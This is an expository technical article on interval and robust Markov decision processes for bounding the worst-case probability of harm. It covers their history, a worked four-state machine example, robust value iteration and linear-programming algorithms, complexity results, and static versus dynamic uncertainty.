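# Interval and robust Markov decision processes for bounding the probability of harm

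## Markov decision processes with uncertain probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state, partly by chance and partly according to the actions somebody chooses. If one of the states represents an accident, an MDP can be used to calculate the probability that the accident ever happens. This calculation requires the exact probability of every move, but these probabilities are rarely known. A robust MDP replaces them with a set of candidate probabilities. The simplest kind is an interval MDP, in which each probability has a lower and an upper limit. The result is then an upper bound on the probability of the accident, which is the highest value under any candidate in the set.

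### The model when every probability is known

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define an MDP as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function P and a reward function. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and for each state and action these probabilities sum to one. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Most of the literature is about collecting reward, but bounding the probability of harm doesn't require a reward function, because harm depends only on whether a run ever enters a bad state.

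A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it maps the entire history to a probability distribution over actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy always selects a single action. Fixing a policy removes all choice from the model and leaves a Markov chain, called the induced chain. This chain has the same states as the MDP if the policy is stationary, but if the policy has memory, the chain's states are entire histories, of which there are infinitely many.

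We mark one state as unsafe and make it absorbing, meaning that the system never leaves it. This does not change the probability of harm, because what the system does afterwards cannot change whether the harm occurred. Let h(s) be the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state from s in the induced chain. Then h is 1 at the unsafe state, 0 at every state from which no path leads there, and everywhere else the average of h over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. These are linear equations. A finite-horizon version counts only harm within a stated number of steps.

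For example, a machine working through a job might have four states: N (normal), F (faulty), H (harm) and G (finished). H and G are absorbing. In N the operator can run the machine fast or slow, and in F the only action is repair. The table gives a best guess for each transition probability, followed by the range that the modeller does not rule out.

| Action | to N | to F | to H | to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
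| fast (in N) | – | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) | 0.015 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.785 (0.65 to 0.89) |
| slow (in N) | – | 0.07 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.035 (0.03 to 0.04) | 0.895 (0.86 to 0.92) |
| repair (in F) | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | – | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) | 0.35 (0.20 to 0.50) |

Ignore the ranges for the moment. Under the policy "always fast" the equations are

h(N) = 0.015 + 0.20 · h(F)
h(F) = 0.10 + 0.55 · h(N)

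with h(H) = 1 and h(G) = 0 already filled in. (The zero for G has to come from outside. G's own equation reads h(G) = h(G), which any number satisfies.) Substituting the second line into the first gives h(N) = 0.035 / 0.89, or 3.9%. Under "always slow" the same steps give 0.042 / 0.9615, or 4.4%. Running fast produces nearly three times as many faults, but it has less than half the direct risk of harm, and on these numbers the second effect wins. So fast looks safer.

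The horizon makes little difference here. Under "always fast", the probability of harm is 1.5% within one step, 3.5% within two, and already 3.9% within four. The policy "fast until the first fault, then slow", which requires memory, is in between, at 4.0%.

### Why the probabilities are rarely exact

Suppose the best guess for fast came from a log of 200 fast steps, with 3 harms, 40 faults and 157 finishes. Those counts give exactly the numbers in the table. If just one of the finishes had been a harm, the estimate for direct harm would be 0.02 instead of 0.015, the total for "always fast" would be 4.5%, and the recommendation would switch to slow. Slow is safer whenever fast's direct harm probability is above about 0.019, which is near the bottom of the range from 0.01 to 0.05 that the modeller considers possible.

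This fragility is the usual reason for studying interval and robust Markov decision processes. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, observed that people typically estimate transition probabilities from historical data and then compute the best policy as though the estimates were exact. Since the best policy can be quite sensitive to small changes in the probabilities, ignoring the estimation error can badly degrade the result. Suilen and colleagues point out that errors also compound over a run through the estimated model, so small errors in individual transition probabilities may add up to a large error in the final value.

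More data would reduce some of this uncertainty, but not all of it. Models of real systems often have too many states to build in full, so analysts sample runs instead, which introduces statistical error even when the system's design is completely known. Uncertainty also arises when a model combines many detailed states into one, a case Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) considered in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. The detailed states generally have different transition probabilities, so the combined state has a range of probabilities rather than a single correct value, however much data one collects.

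Statisticians distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that belongs to the system itself, like the 20% chance of a fault when the machine runs fast. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more observation could reduce, like not knowing whether that 20% is really 12% or 28%. Suilen and colleagues warn against assuming that an MDP's probabilities represent the first kind and the ranges around them the second. Whether more data would shrink the ranges is a separate question about the situation being modelled, and the mathematics does not depend on the answer.

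A modeller could also take a Bayesian approach and put a probability distribution over the unknown probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, objected that this requires perfect knowledge of the whole prior, which makes it hard to apply in practice. This objection seems right when the modeller can justify bounds on the probabilities but can't say which values within them are more likely. It is less convincing when there is good information about likelihoods. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone flying in uncertain weather, where past records show how often each kind of weather occurs. Ignoring those records and guarding against the worst weather imaginable can produce an overly conservative answer.

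### Uncertainty sets, nature and the upper harm probability

A robust MDP is an MDP whose transition function is replaced by an uncertainty set, the set of transition probabilities that the modeller does not rule out. Suilen and colleagues give every transition its own variable and define the uncertainty set as all assignments of numbers to these variables that meet some stated constraints and give a proper probability distribution for every state and action. A robust MDP therefore amounts to a collection of ordinary MDPs that share their states and actions and differ only in their transition probabilities.

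In an interval MDP, the constraints are a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability separately. In an L1-MDP, they limit the total deviation of a whole distribution from a best guess. If that limit is 0.04 for the action fast, at most 0.02 of probability can move from one outcome to another, so the probability of direct harm could rise from 0.015 to at most 0.035. In a multi-environment MDP, the set of possible transition functions is a finite list, perhaps with one for each kind of world that a robot might be in. Constraints can also tie transitions together, for example by requiring the chance of a fault under one action to be exactly twice the chance under another. Interval MDPs allow no such ties between different state-action pairs, and much of their convenience comes from this independence.

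The standard definition of an interval MDP also requires each transition either to be absent, with both limits zero, or to have a lower limit above zero. Every candidate model then has the same possible transitions, so the same states can reach the unsafe state in all of them. The example meets this condition. Some interval methods do not require it, but the standard algorithms rely on it.

Within one state and action, the probabilities must sum to one, so the limits constrain each other. In the faulty state, repair leads back to N with probability up to 0.70 and to H with probability up to 0.15. These cannot both be at their maximum, because that would leave 0.15 for G, whose lower limit is 0.20. Treating the upper limits in the table as one distribution would therefore give a higher bound than any candidate model justifies.

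Philosophers and statisticians call such a set of distributions a credal set. It represents someone's beliefs when no single distribution is justified, and it is usually closed and convex. (Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.) The distributions that the table allows for fast form a quadrilateral, whose corners have H at 0.01 or 0.05 and F at 0.10 or 0.30, with G taking up the rest. The set for repair is a hexagon because the limits on G cut off two corners. A credal set gives an event a range of probabilities, with a lower and an upper end, instead of a single probability.

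An uncertainty set is in this sense a credal set over the system's dynamics, although some uncertainty sets are not convex. For example, a multi-environment MDP has a finite list of environments, and a mixture of two of them is usually not on the list.

The upper end of the range is what matters for safety. For a policy π and a starting state s, the upper harm probability is

U(π, s) = max over all P in the uncertainty set of h(π, P, s)

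where h(π, P, s) is the probability, under policy π and transition probabilities P, of ever reaching the unsafe state from s (or of reaching it within a stated horizon). Strictly speaking the maximum should be a supremum, since an uncertainty set with open edges might approach its worst value without attaining it.

The literature describes this maximum as a move in a game by an imagined adversary, called nature, that picks the most harmful transition probabilities from the uncertainty set. Using the bound doesn't require believing that the world is hostile, because a bound that holds for nature's choice also holds for any other choice from the set. In Iyengar's account, the decision maker chooses a policy first, and the adversary observes it and then picks the worst probabilities for that policy. An upper harm probability is therefore defined for a particular policy rather than for the system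 as a whole, and finding the safest policy requires minimising U over policies. The definition above leaves open whether nature picks once for the whole run or again at each step.

The original papers use opposite sign conventions. In Iyengar's paper, a decision maker maximises reward while an adversary minimises it, whereas in Nilim and El Ghaoui's, a controller minimises cost while nature maximises it. The harm version is a special case of the latter. If entering H has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected total cost equals the probability of harm.

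The true probability of harm under π is at most U(π, s) if the true transition probabilities lie in the uncertainty set, but may exceed it otherwise. In the example, using the bound also changes which policy is recommended. The upper bound on the probability of harm from N is about 12% for "always fast" and about 6% for "always slow", whereas the best-guess probabilities favour "always fast".

### Where the idea came from

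These models have many names because researchers in several fields developed them for different purposes. Interval MDPs are also called bounded-parameter MDPs or uncertain MDPs. Iyengar used the term "ambiguous" MDPs and reserved "uncertainty" for randomness with known probabilities.

Operations research took up the problem first, in a technical report by Silver (1963), *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated it both as a game and in Bayesian terms. For the game, they adapted policy iteration, a standard algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, to a worst case (max-min) and a best case (max-max). They then used the two resulting policies to bound the return in the Bayesian version. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov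 Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the unknown probabilities by a finite number of linear inequalities. They thought this form suited both statistical confidence limits and statements of likelihood in ordinary language. For example, an expert's statement that a fault is "at least twice as likely as harm" can be written as a linear inequality.

Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, used sets of probabilities for a different purpose. In *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, Jonsson and Larsen (1991) wanted to specify how reliable a concurrent or distributed system must be without fixing every detail of its construction. Their specifications look like transition systems whose arrows carry sets of allowed probabilities. In operations research such sets expressed ignorance, but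 here they express freedom for the builder, so any process whose probabilities fall in the sets is an acceptable implementation. One specification refines another if it allows only processes that the other also allows. When the sets are intervals, the specification is an interval Markov chain, and *Consistency and refinement for interval Markov chains* describes its standard meaning as the set of all Markov chains that satisfy the intervals. Adding a decision maker to an interval Markov chain gives an interval MDP.

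Givan, Leach and Dean introduced the interval model to artificial intelligence in a 1997 report and then in the journal article *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000). They put intervals on the rewards as well as the probabilities, and presented the model as an efficiently solvable special case of a broader class of models with imprecise parameters that operations researchers had been studying. One intended use was lumping states together, as described above.

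The general theory dates from two papers published in operations research journals in 2005. One of them, Iyengar (2005), appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research*. Iyengar drew on work in economics about decision makers who hold several priors at once, and proved that the main results of dynamic programming carry over to the robust case if the uncertainty set satisfies an independence condition. Dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. In the earlier report version, he criticized Satia and Lave, White and Eldeib, and others for constraining the probabilities without discussing how to construct the constraints, and said their methods required at least an order of magnitude more computation than the ordinary problem. The first criticism is perhaps a little hard on White and Eldeib, who did point to confidence limits.

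The other paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (*Operations Research*, 2005), drew on robust control, the engineering of controllers that tolerate errors in their model. Nilim and El Ghaoui built uncertainty sets from the statistics of the data and found that solving the robust problem then takes almost no more computation than solving the classical one. In a path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the classical strategy, even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. The two groups worked independently and did not entirely agree about who had shown what. Iyengar credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with being first to use sets based on confidence regions, but said that their 2002 report stated the robust recursion without proving that it gives the right value.

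In the short version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui argued that interval matrices may represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They preferred sets that contain every distribution under which the observed data would be reasonably likely. Still, intervals are easy to specify and require little computation, and they are the form of robust MDP that existing software mostly supports.

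Much of this work concerned discounted rewards, where a payoff counts for less the later it comes. A harm bound uses no discount, because an accident on the thousandth step is as bad as one on the first. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the methods for bounded-parameter MDPs to reachability, the probability of reaching a given set of states. The extension requires care because discounting guarantees that the reward equations have a single solution. Without it, the equations can include one like h(G) = h(G), which any value satisfies, and an algorithm that starts from the wrong value at such a state will never correct it.

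## Computing the worst-case probability of harm

The upper harm probability is a maximum over infinitely many candidate models, so trying them one by one is hopeless. The independence of the limits in an interval MDP offers a way around this. Nature can make its most harmful choice at each state and action separately, and one huge optimisation breaks up into many small ones. (The literature calls uncertainty sets with this independence rectangular. Ties between states make the problem much harder.)

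### The robust update

Let x_s be the worst-case probability of ever reaching H from state s under a fixed policy. As before, x_H = 1 and x_G = 0. In every other state the policy picks some action a, and

x_s = max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · x_s′

where P(s, a) is the set of distributions that the modeller does not rule out for that action, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the equation for h from the exact model, except that nature now picks the weights of the average. To find the safest policy instead of evaluating a given one, put a minimum over actions in front:

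x_s = min over a of max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · x_s′

Robust value iteration solves these equations by starting from x_s = 0 everywhere except at H, then repeatedly computing the right-hand side for every state and using the results as the new values. If nature may choose the transition probabilities again at each step, the value after k rounds is the worst-case probability of harm within k steps, so the method also gives finite-horizon bounds.

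Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, works with the corresponding equation for discounted reward. There, each update multiplies the distance between any two sets of values by at most the discount factor, so the iteration reaches the same solution from any starting point. This argument fails without a discount. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, proved that the iteration still works if it starts from zero, because the values then rise towards the smallest non-negative solution, which is the true probability. Their proof covers policies that try to reach a target, and they expected similar proofs to work for the other cases. A small change from one round to the next does not prove that the values are near their limit, so deciding when to stop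 is a separate problem.

### The worst case in a single step

The inner maximum asks for the most harmful distribution within one set of limits, given the current values of the successors. For intervals, a short procedure finds it:

1. Sort the successors from most to least harmful, using their current values.
2. Give each successor its lower limit.
3. Hand out the spare probability in sorted order, filling each successor to its upper limit before moving on to the next, until none is left.

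In any other distribution, some probability could move from a less harmful successor to a more harmful one without breaking a limit. Such a move never lowers the weighted average, so the procedure finds the maximum.

For the action repair, the lower limits are 0.05 for H, 0.40 for N and 0.20 for G. They add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to assign. Adding 0.10 to H brings it to its upper limit of 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to N, which ends at 0.65, below its upper limit of 0.70, and G stays at 0.20. The worst case for repair is therefore x_F = 0.15 + 0.65 · x_N.

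The worst-case transition probabilities depend only on the order of the states' values. Wu and Koutsoukos used Givan, Leach and Dean's theorem that, for a given policy and ordering of the states, a single model is the worst one for every state at once. The states therefore need to be sorted only once per round for all states and actions, so the update takes little more computation than in an ordinary MDP.

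An L1 ball, the uncertainty set of an L1-MDP, needs a different procedure. If the budget for total deviation is d, nature can move at most d/2 of probability mass. In the worst case, it moves this amount from the safest successor to the most harmful one, drawing on the next safest when the first runs out. For example, with a budget of 0.80 for repair, nature can move 0.40. It takes all 0.35 from G and another 0.05 from N, which leaves H and N at 0.50 each.

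The modeller has to restrict an L1 ball to successors that are really possible. Otherwise, the ball lets nature send probability to any state, including states that the action could never reach. Even with a tiny budget at G, nature could then move a little probability from G to H at every step, and without a discount the probability of harm would climb to one.

### The example in full

In the faulty state there is only one action, so x_F = 0.15 + 0.65 · x_N holds under both policies. For fast, the lower limits leave 0.24 to hand out. H takes 0.04 and F takes 0.20, so both end at their upper limits and G stays at 0.65. For slow, the spare probability is only 0.06, of which H takes 0.01 and F takes 0.05. This gives

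x_N = 0.05 + 0.30 · x_F (always fast)
x_N = 0.04 + 0.10 · x_F (always slow)

Substituting for x_F gives x_N = 0.095 / 0.805, or 11.8%, for "always fast", and x_N = 0.055 / 0.935, or 5.9%, for "always slow". Robust value iteration converges to the 11.8%, and its first four values are 5.0%, 9.5%, 10.5% and 11.4%, the worst-case probabilities of harm within one, two, three and four steps.

The same procedure gives the lowest probability of harm when the order is reversed, so that the safest successors receive probability first. The equation for repair becomes x_F = 0.05 + 0.45 · x_N, the equation for fast becomes x_N = 0.01 + 0.10 · x_F, and the equation for slow becomes x_N = 0.03 + 0.05 · x_F.

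| Policy | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| always fast | 1.6% | 3.9% | 11.8% |
| always slow | 3.3% | 4.4% | 5.9% |

Fast is safer on the best guess and in the best case, but its worst-case probability of harm is twice that of slow. Its worst-case direct risk (0.05 against 0.04) and fault rate (0.30 against 0.10) are both higher, so slow is safer in the worst case whatever the value of x_F.

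The ranking reverses because the modeller knows much less about fast than about slow. If every action instead had an L1 ball with the same budget of 0.04 around its best guess, both policies would have an upper harm probability of about 6.6%. The bound penalises poorly understood actions as well as dangerous ones. A cautious operator wants this if the width of each interval reflects the evidence. But if somebody picked wide intervals for fast just to be safe, the recommendation to run slow results from that choice and not from anything about the machine.

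### The most harm any controller could do

Finding the safest policy is a different problem from finding how much harm any policy could cause. The second problem matters when the operator can't choose or inspect the controller and wants a bound that holds whatever the controller does. In the example the bound is 11.8%, because the most harmful thing a controller can do is run fast. The bound also holds for controllers that randomise or remember the past.

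For this question the policy and nature pull in the same direction, so they act as one player who maximises harm. The value of each state must then be at least as large as the value of every action under every allowed distribution, and the answer is the smallest set of numbers that satisfies all these conditions. In the example, this means minimising x_N + x_F subject to

x_N ≥ 0.05 + 0.30 · x_F
x_N ≥ 0.04 + 0.10 · x_F
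x_F ≥ 0.15 + 0.65 · x_N

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Standard software solves linear programs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size).

These constraints already use the worst distributions, which depend on the order of the values. In a larger model nobody knows this order in advance. A condition for every allowed distribution would mean infinitely many constraints, but linear programming duality replaces them with a few. For each state and action, introduce a number λ and two non-negative numbers α and β for each successor i, with x_i = λ + α_i − β_i, and require

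x_s ≥ λ + Σ u_i · α_i − Σ l_i · β_i

where l_i and u_i are the lower and upper limits. The right-hand side is never below the true worst case, because no probability can exceed its u_i or fall below its l_i. It equals the worst case when λ is the value of the successor at which the spare probability runs out. For repair this successor is N. Setting λ = x_N gives x_N + 0.15 · (1 − x_N) − 0.20 · x_N, which is 0.15 + 0.65 · x_N again.

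Pérez credits Puggelli and colleagues (2013) with linear programs of this kind for general convex uncertainty sets.

### The safest policy as a game

Finding the safest policy is harder because the policy now minimizes the probability of harm while nature maximizes it. A state's value only has to match the value of its least harmful action, so the condition becomes "x_N is at least the value of fast or at least the value of slow". An "or" between two constraints is not a linear constraint, and nobody knows how to write the whole problem as one linear program of reasonable size.

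The problem is equivalent to a stochastic game between the policy and nature. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) spells out the translation. At each state, the policy picks an action. Nature sees this action and picks a corner of the corresponding uncertainty set. Chance then draws the next state from the distribution at that corner. Restricting nature to corners does not weaken it, since every allowed distribution is a mixture of corners and nature can choose among corners at random.

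After this translation, known theorems about games apply. In a finite game of this type, both players have optimal strategies that need neither memory nor randomness. There is therefore always a safest policy that is stationary and deterministic, and nature has a worst-case reply that uses one fixed corner for each state and action. The policy "fast until the first fault, then slow" uses memory, and its upper harm probability of 10.6% lies between those of the two stationary policies. No policy with memory can have an upper harm probability below the 5.9% of "always slow".

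The drawback is the number of corners. The example has only 14, with four each for fast and slow and six for repair. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, show how quickly the number can grow. In their example, an action has 2k + 1 successors, each with a probability between 1/(4k + 2) and 3/(4k + 2). At every corner, k successors are at their lower limit, k are at their upper limit, and one is at the midpoint of its interval. The number of corners is therefore 2k + 1 times the number of ways to choose k items out of 2k. (The paper prints the denominators as 2k + 2, which looks like a slip, since those intervals would have only 2k + 1 corners.) A single action in a single state therefore has 6 corners with three successors, 2,772 with eleven, and almost 3.9 million with twenty-one.

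Robust value iteration never lists the corners, because the sorting procedure finds the worst-case corner directly. The large number of corners is therefore a problem only for methods that build the game explicitly.

### A linear program for a fixed policy

Robust value iteration approaches the bound without ever quite reaching it. Asadi and colleagues give a linear program that computes the exact bound for a fixed policy. They picture one unit of probability entering at the starting state and flowing through the model until it ends up somewhere permanently safe or unsafe. Let n_s be the expected number of visits to state s, and f_ss′ the expected number of moves from s to s′. For "always fast" starting in N, the constraints are:

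- **Conservation.** Visits to a state equal what enters there at the start plus what flows in, so n_N = 1 + f_FN and n_F = f_NF.
- **Splitting.** Each visit ends with exactly one move, so f_NF + f_NH + f_NG = n_N, and likewise for F.
- **Admissibility.** The proportions in which flow leaves a state must respect the intervals, for example 0.10 · n_N ≤ f_NF ≤ 0.30 · n_N.

All visit counts and flows must be nonnegative. In the worst case, the probability of reaching a safe state is as low as possible, so the program minimises the flow into G. The upper harm probability is one minus this minimum.

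Admissibility limits nature's choice, which is the ratio f_NF / n_N. A limit on a ratio of two unknowns is not linear, but multiplying through by n_N makes it linear. The same step works for any uncertainty set defined by linear inequalities. An L1 ball over k successors would need exponentially many inequalities if written in the probabilities alone, but adding one variable per successor for the size of its deviation reduces the number to 2k + 1.

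For "always fast" the solution has 1.24 expected visits to N and 0.37 to F. The flow into G is 0.882, so the worst-case probability of harm is again 11.8%. Unlike the value x_N alone, the flows also show where the harm arises. Of the 0.118 that reaches H, 0.062 comes directly from running the machine and 0.056 from repairing it. Almost half the worst-case harm happens during repair, although F accounts for less than a quarter of the visits. An engineer who wanted to lower the bound might well start by collecting better data on repairs.

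Before solving the program, the method makes a state absorbing if a run from it is certain to be safe or if nature can make harm certain. This also handles loops. Nature might be able to keep a run circling among the remaining states for ever, but the run would then never reach H, so circling doesn't raise the probability of harm. The method therefore works even when some lower limits are zero and nature can remove transitions.

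### Improving the policy step by step

Asadi and colleagues use this linear program inside policy iteration. The algorithm starts with any stationary deterministic policy, evaluates it exactly, and uses the resulting values to compute the one-step worst case of every action. In each state where another action has a better worst case than the current one, the policy switches to that action. The process then repeats.

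In the example, the algorithm starts with the policy "always fast", whose worst-case probability of harm is 11.8% from N and 22.7% from F. Taking one slow step from N and then following the old policy gives a worst case of 0.04 + 0.10 · 0.227, or 6.3%, so the algorithm switches to slow. The new values are 5.9% and 18.8%. A fast step from N would now give 10.6%, which is higher than 5.9%, so the algorithm stops.

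This is the whole algorithm for discounted reward, but for harm it can stop too early. Suppose the operator could also switch the machine off in F, so that it stays in F forever and does no further damage. Starting in N, running slow and switching off after the first fault has an upper harm probability of only 4.0%. But if the current policy repairs in F, the one-step value of switching off is the current value of F, 18.8%. This equals the value of repairing, so the algorithm never selects switching off.

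So when no action gives a strict improvement, Asadi and colleagues add a second kind of step. They group the states that have equal values and check whether the policy can keep the run safe with certainty inside such a group, using only actions that look as good as the current one. In the example, switching off passes this test, and the policy adopts it. (Robust value iteration from zero avoids the trap, because the value of F starts at zero and stays there. Starting from one, it would get stuck at 18.8% as well.)

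Each round produces a strictly better policy, so the algorithm never repeats one and needs at most |A|^|S| rounds, the number of stationary deterministic policies. This bound is exponential, but the algorithm uses only polynomial memory, whereas the explicit game may not fit in memory.

Asadi and colleagues compared their algorithm with solving the explicit game, on an ordinary computer with a limit of 120 seconds per run. They used L1 balls and L∞ balls, which limit the deviation of each probability separately and so amount to intervals. Both methods returned the same values on every problem, but which was faster depended on the number of successors per action. On randomly generated models and an inventory problem, where this number grows with the size of the model, the game solver reached the time limit at a few hundred states. The new algorithm handled models about ten times larger, up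 to roughly 1,200 states for the inventory problem, and was 10 to 100 times faster on the largest models that both could solve. On Frozen Lake, a grid world in which each move has at most three possible outcomes, the game solver was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states.

This is good evidence against building the explicit game when actions have many successors, but little evidence about whether someone with an interval MDP should switch from robust value iteration, which the comparison did not include. For L1 and L∞ balls, the sorting procedures also avoid enumerating the corners, so robust value iteration is probably a stronger alternative than the explicit game, at least for users who can accept an approximate answer.

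Bahmani and colleagues improve nature's strategy instead of the policy. With nature's choices fixed, the model is an ordinary MDP, and a small linear program finds its best policy. Nature then responds to the resulting values with the sorting procedure, and the two steps alternate until the values stop changing. In the example, nature could start with the best-guess probabilities, for which the safest policy is "always fast", with a 3.9% probability of harm. After nature's first response, the safest policy is "always slow", at 5.9%, and nature has no better response.

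They tested this on models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 7,200 states and almost 15 million transitions, far more than in the experiments by Asadi and colleagues. The running time was similar to that of value iteration, and on a model with 1,600 states the values settled after about five rounds. Asadi and colleagues argue for improving nature partly because evaluating a fixed policy requires a linear program with a variable for every corner, but the flow program avoids this requirement. Their method still has the advantage of using linear programs that involve only ordinary MDPs, but it is no longer the only way to avoid the exponential blow-up.

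### How hard the problem is in general

Complexity theorists usually study a yes-or-no version of the problem, such as whether there is a policy whose upper harm probability is at most 5%. The two main recent results look similar but concern different objectives. Pérez studied discounted reward, whereas Asadi and colleagues studied undiscounted objectives, which include the probability of harm. Both assume independent uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities.

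| Problem | Discounted reward (Pérez) | Undiscounted objectives, including harm (Asadi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a fixed policy | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decide whether some policy meets a threshold | in NP | in NP and in coNP |
| Policy iteration | polynomial time for a fixed discount factor | at most \|A\|^\|S\| rounds |
| Lower limit on difficulty | at least as hard as parity games | at least as hard as stochastic parity games |

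A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Here the proof of a "yes" is the policy itself, which the computer checks by evaluating it. The proof of a "no" is a list of nature's worst distributions. In the original example (without the off switch), no policy keeps the probability of harm to 5% or less, because fixing those distributions leaves an ordinary MDP in which even the best policy has a 5.9% probability of harm. The list needs only one corner for each state and action, so it stays short however many corners there are.

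In a parity game, two players move a token around a graph whose nodes carry numbers, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. The stochastic version adds chance moves. Avoiding harm is a simple parity objective, with the number 1 on H and 0 everywhere else. Despite decades of work, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for either type of game, and one for robust MDPs would provide one for both. A problem in both NP and coNP cannot be NP-hard unless the two classes are equal, which most theorists doubt. Finding the safest policy is therefore probably easier than the NP-hard problems, but nobody knows how to do it in polynomial time.

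Computing the worst-case probability of harm is probably no easier than the problem with general parity objectives, which the theorem by Asadi and colleagues covers. Their construction turns any stochastic game into a robust MDP with the same objective, including games in which one player tries to reach a bad state. Bahmani and colleagues point out that stochastic parity games reduce to such reachability games in polynomial time.

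The hardness applies to interval MDPs too. The proofs let nature pick the next state outright, which requires intervals from 0 to 1, and the definitions used by Pérez and by Bahmani and colleagues both allow them. The proofs do not directly cover the narrower definition, under which every possible transition has a lower limit above zero. But a lower limit of one in a billion would give nature almost the same freedom, so this restriction is unlikely to make the problem easy.

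The polynomial-time result for policy iteration doesn't carry over to harm because Pérez's limit on the number of rounds contains the factor 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A harm bound corresponds to γ = 1, which makes the limit infinite. The result for evaluating a policy does carry over, but Pérez claims this only when every candidate model in the uncertainty set has the same possible transitions. Pérez left the general case open in April 2026, and the flow program settled it for policy evaluation four months later.

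In practice, policy iteration needs far fewer rounds than the theoretical limit. Asadi and colleagues saw this in their experiments, and Pérez found the same for discounted reward. He used robust MDPs to compute how differently two states of an ordinary MDP behave, with a discount factor of 0.9. On a model with 10,000 states, policy iteration needed about 8 rounds and six and a half minutes, while value iteration needed 143 rounds and almost an hour and a half. Policy iteration used more memory, because it solves one large linear program per round, while value iteration solves many small ones. With 160,000 states, policy iteration ran out of memory while evaluating its first policy, and value iteration did not finish within the two-hour limit.

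## Whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed or may change

When the machine runs fast, it develops a fault with a probability between 10% and 30%. This could mean that the machine has a single unknown fault rate, or that the rate varies from step to step within those limits. Under static uncertainty, nature picks the probabilities for each state and action once, and they apply at every visit. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature may pick again at each visit. These are Iyengar's terms; Nilim and El Ghaoui called the two versions stationary and time-varying.

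A dynamic adversary can choose the same probabilities every time, so every static choice is also available to it. The dynamic upper harm probability is therefore never below the static one, and it remains a valid bound if the true probabilities are fixed. The static bound may not hold if the probabilities change. Robust value iteration computes the dynamic bound, which may be looser than necessary for a system with fixed probabilities.

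### Which assumption fits which situation

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, give the example of a delivery drone that sometimes drifts off course. If the cause is a dented blade, the drone has some fixed probability of drifting, and the uncertainty is static. If the cause is wind, the probability changes during the flight, and the uncertainty is dynamic.

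The static assumption is usually appropriate when the probabilities are estimated from a log of past runs, provided the machine doesn't wear out or change in some other way. Iyengar considered the dynamic model inappropriate for many applications because the true probabilities are fixed and only the estimate is uncertain. Multi-environment MDPs are also static, since the same environment applies throughout a run.

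A model that combines many detailed states into one needs the dynamic assumption, even if the underlying system never changes. Each time a run enters the combined state, the system may be in a different detailed state with different transition probabilities. Fixing one distribution for all visits would exclude runs that the real system can produce.

Researchers in formal methods draw the same distinction for interval Markov chains, which have no actions. *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains* (Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska, 2013) compares two readings. In the "uncertain Markov chain" reading, the intervals describe a set of ordinary chains, and the environment selects one at the start. In the "interval Markov decision process" reading, the environment selects a new distribution within the intervals at every visit to a state. The second name can be confusing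 because the environment, not the operator, makes the decisions.

### Why the two bounds often agree

Iyengar proved that the static and dynamic values are equal for any stationary policy when rewards are discounted, the horizon is infinite, and nature's choice at one state and action doesn't restrict its choice elsewhere. This holds because nature has a best choice at each state that doesn't depend on time. With an infinite horizon, the future looks the same on the hundredth visit to a state as on the first, so the same distribution is worst on both visits.

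For every state, the proof chooses a distribution that is worst given the dynamic values, up to a small error. It then holds these distributions fixed and bounds the gap between the resulting static value and the dynamic one. The gap at any state is at most the discount factor times the average gap at the next state, plus the small error. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that the gap can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough error.

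The probability of harm is not discounted, so this proof doesn't cover it. Chen and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the probability of ever reaching a set of states in an interval Markov chain. Every ordinary chain in the set corresponds to an environment that always repeats its choices, so allowing the choices to change can't narrow the bounds. They then use a standard theorem about MDPs, that choices depending only on the current state can achieve the highest and lowest reachability probabilities. Such choices define a single ordinary chain within the intervals, so the two readings give the same upper and lower bounds, and each bound is attained by a chain in the set.

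In the machine example, the worst distribution for the first repair is also the worst for the tenth, so the upper harm probabilities of 11.8% for "always fast" and 5.9% for "always slow" hold whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed or change.

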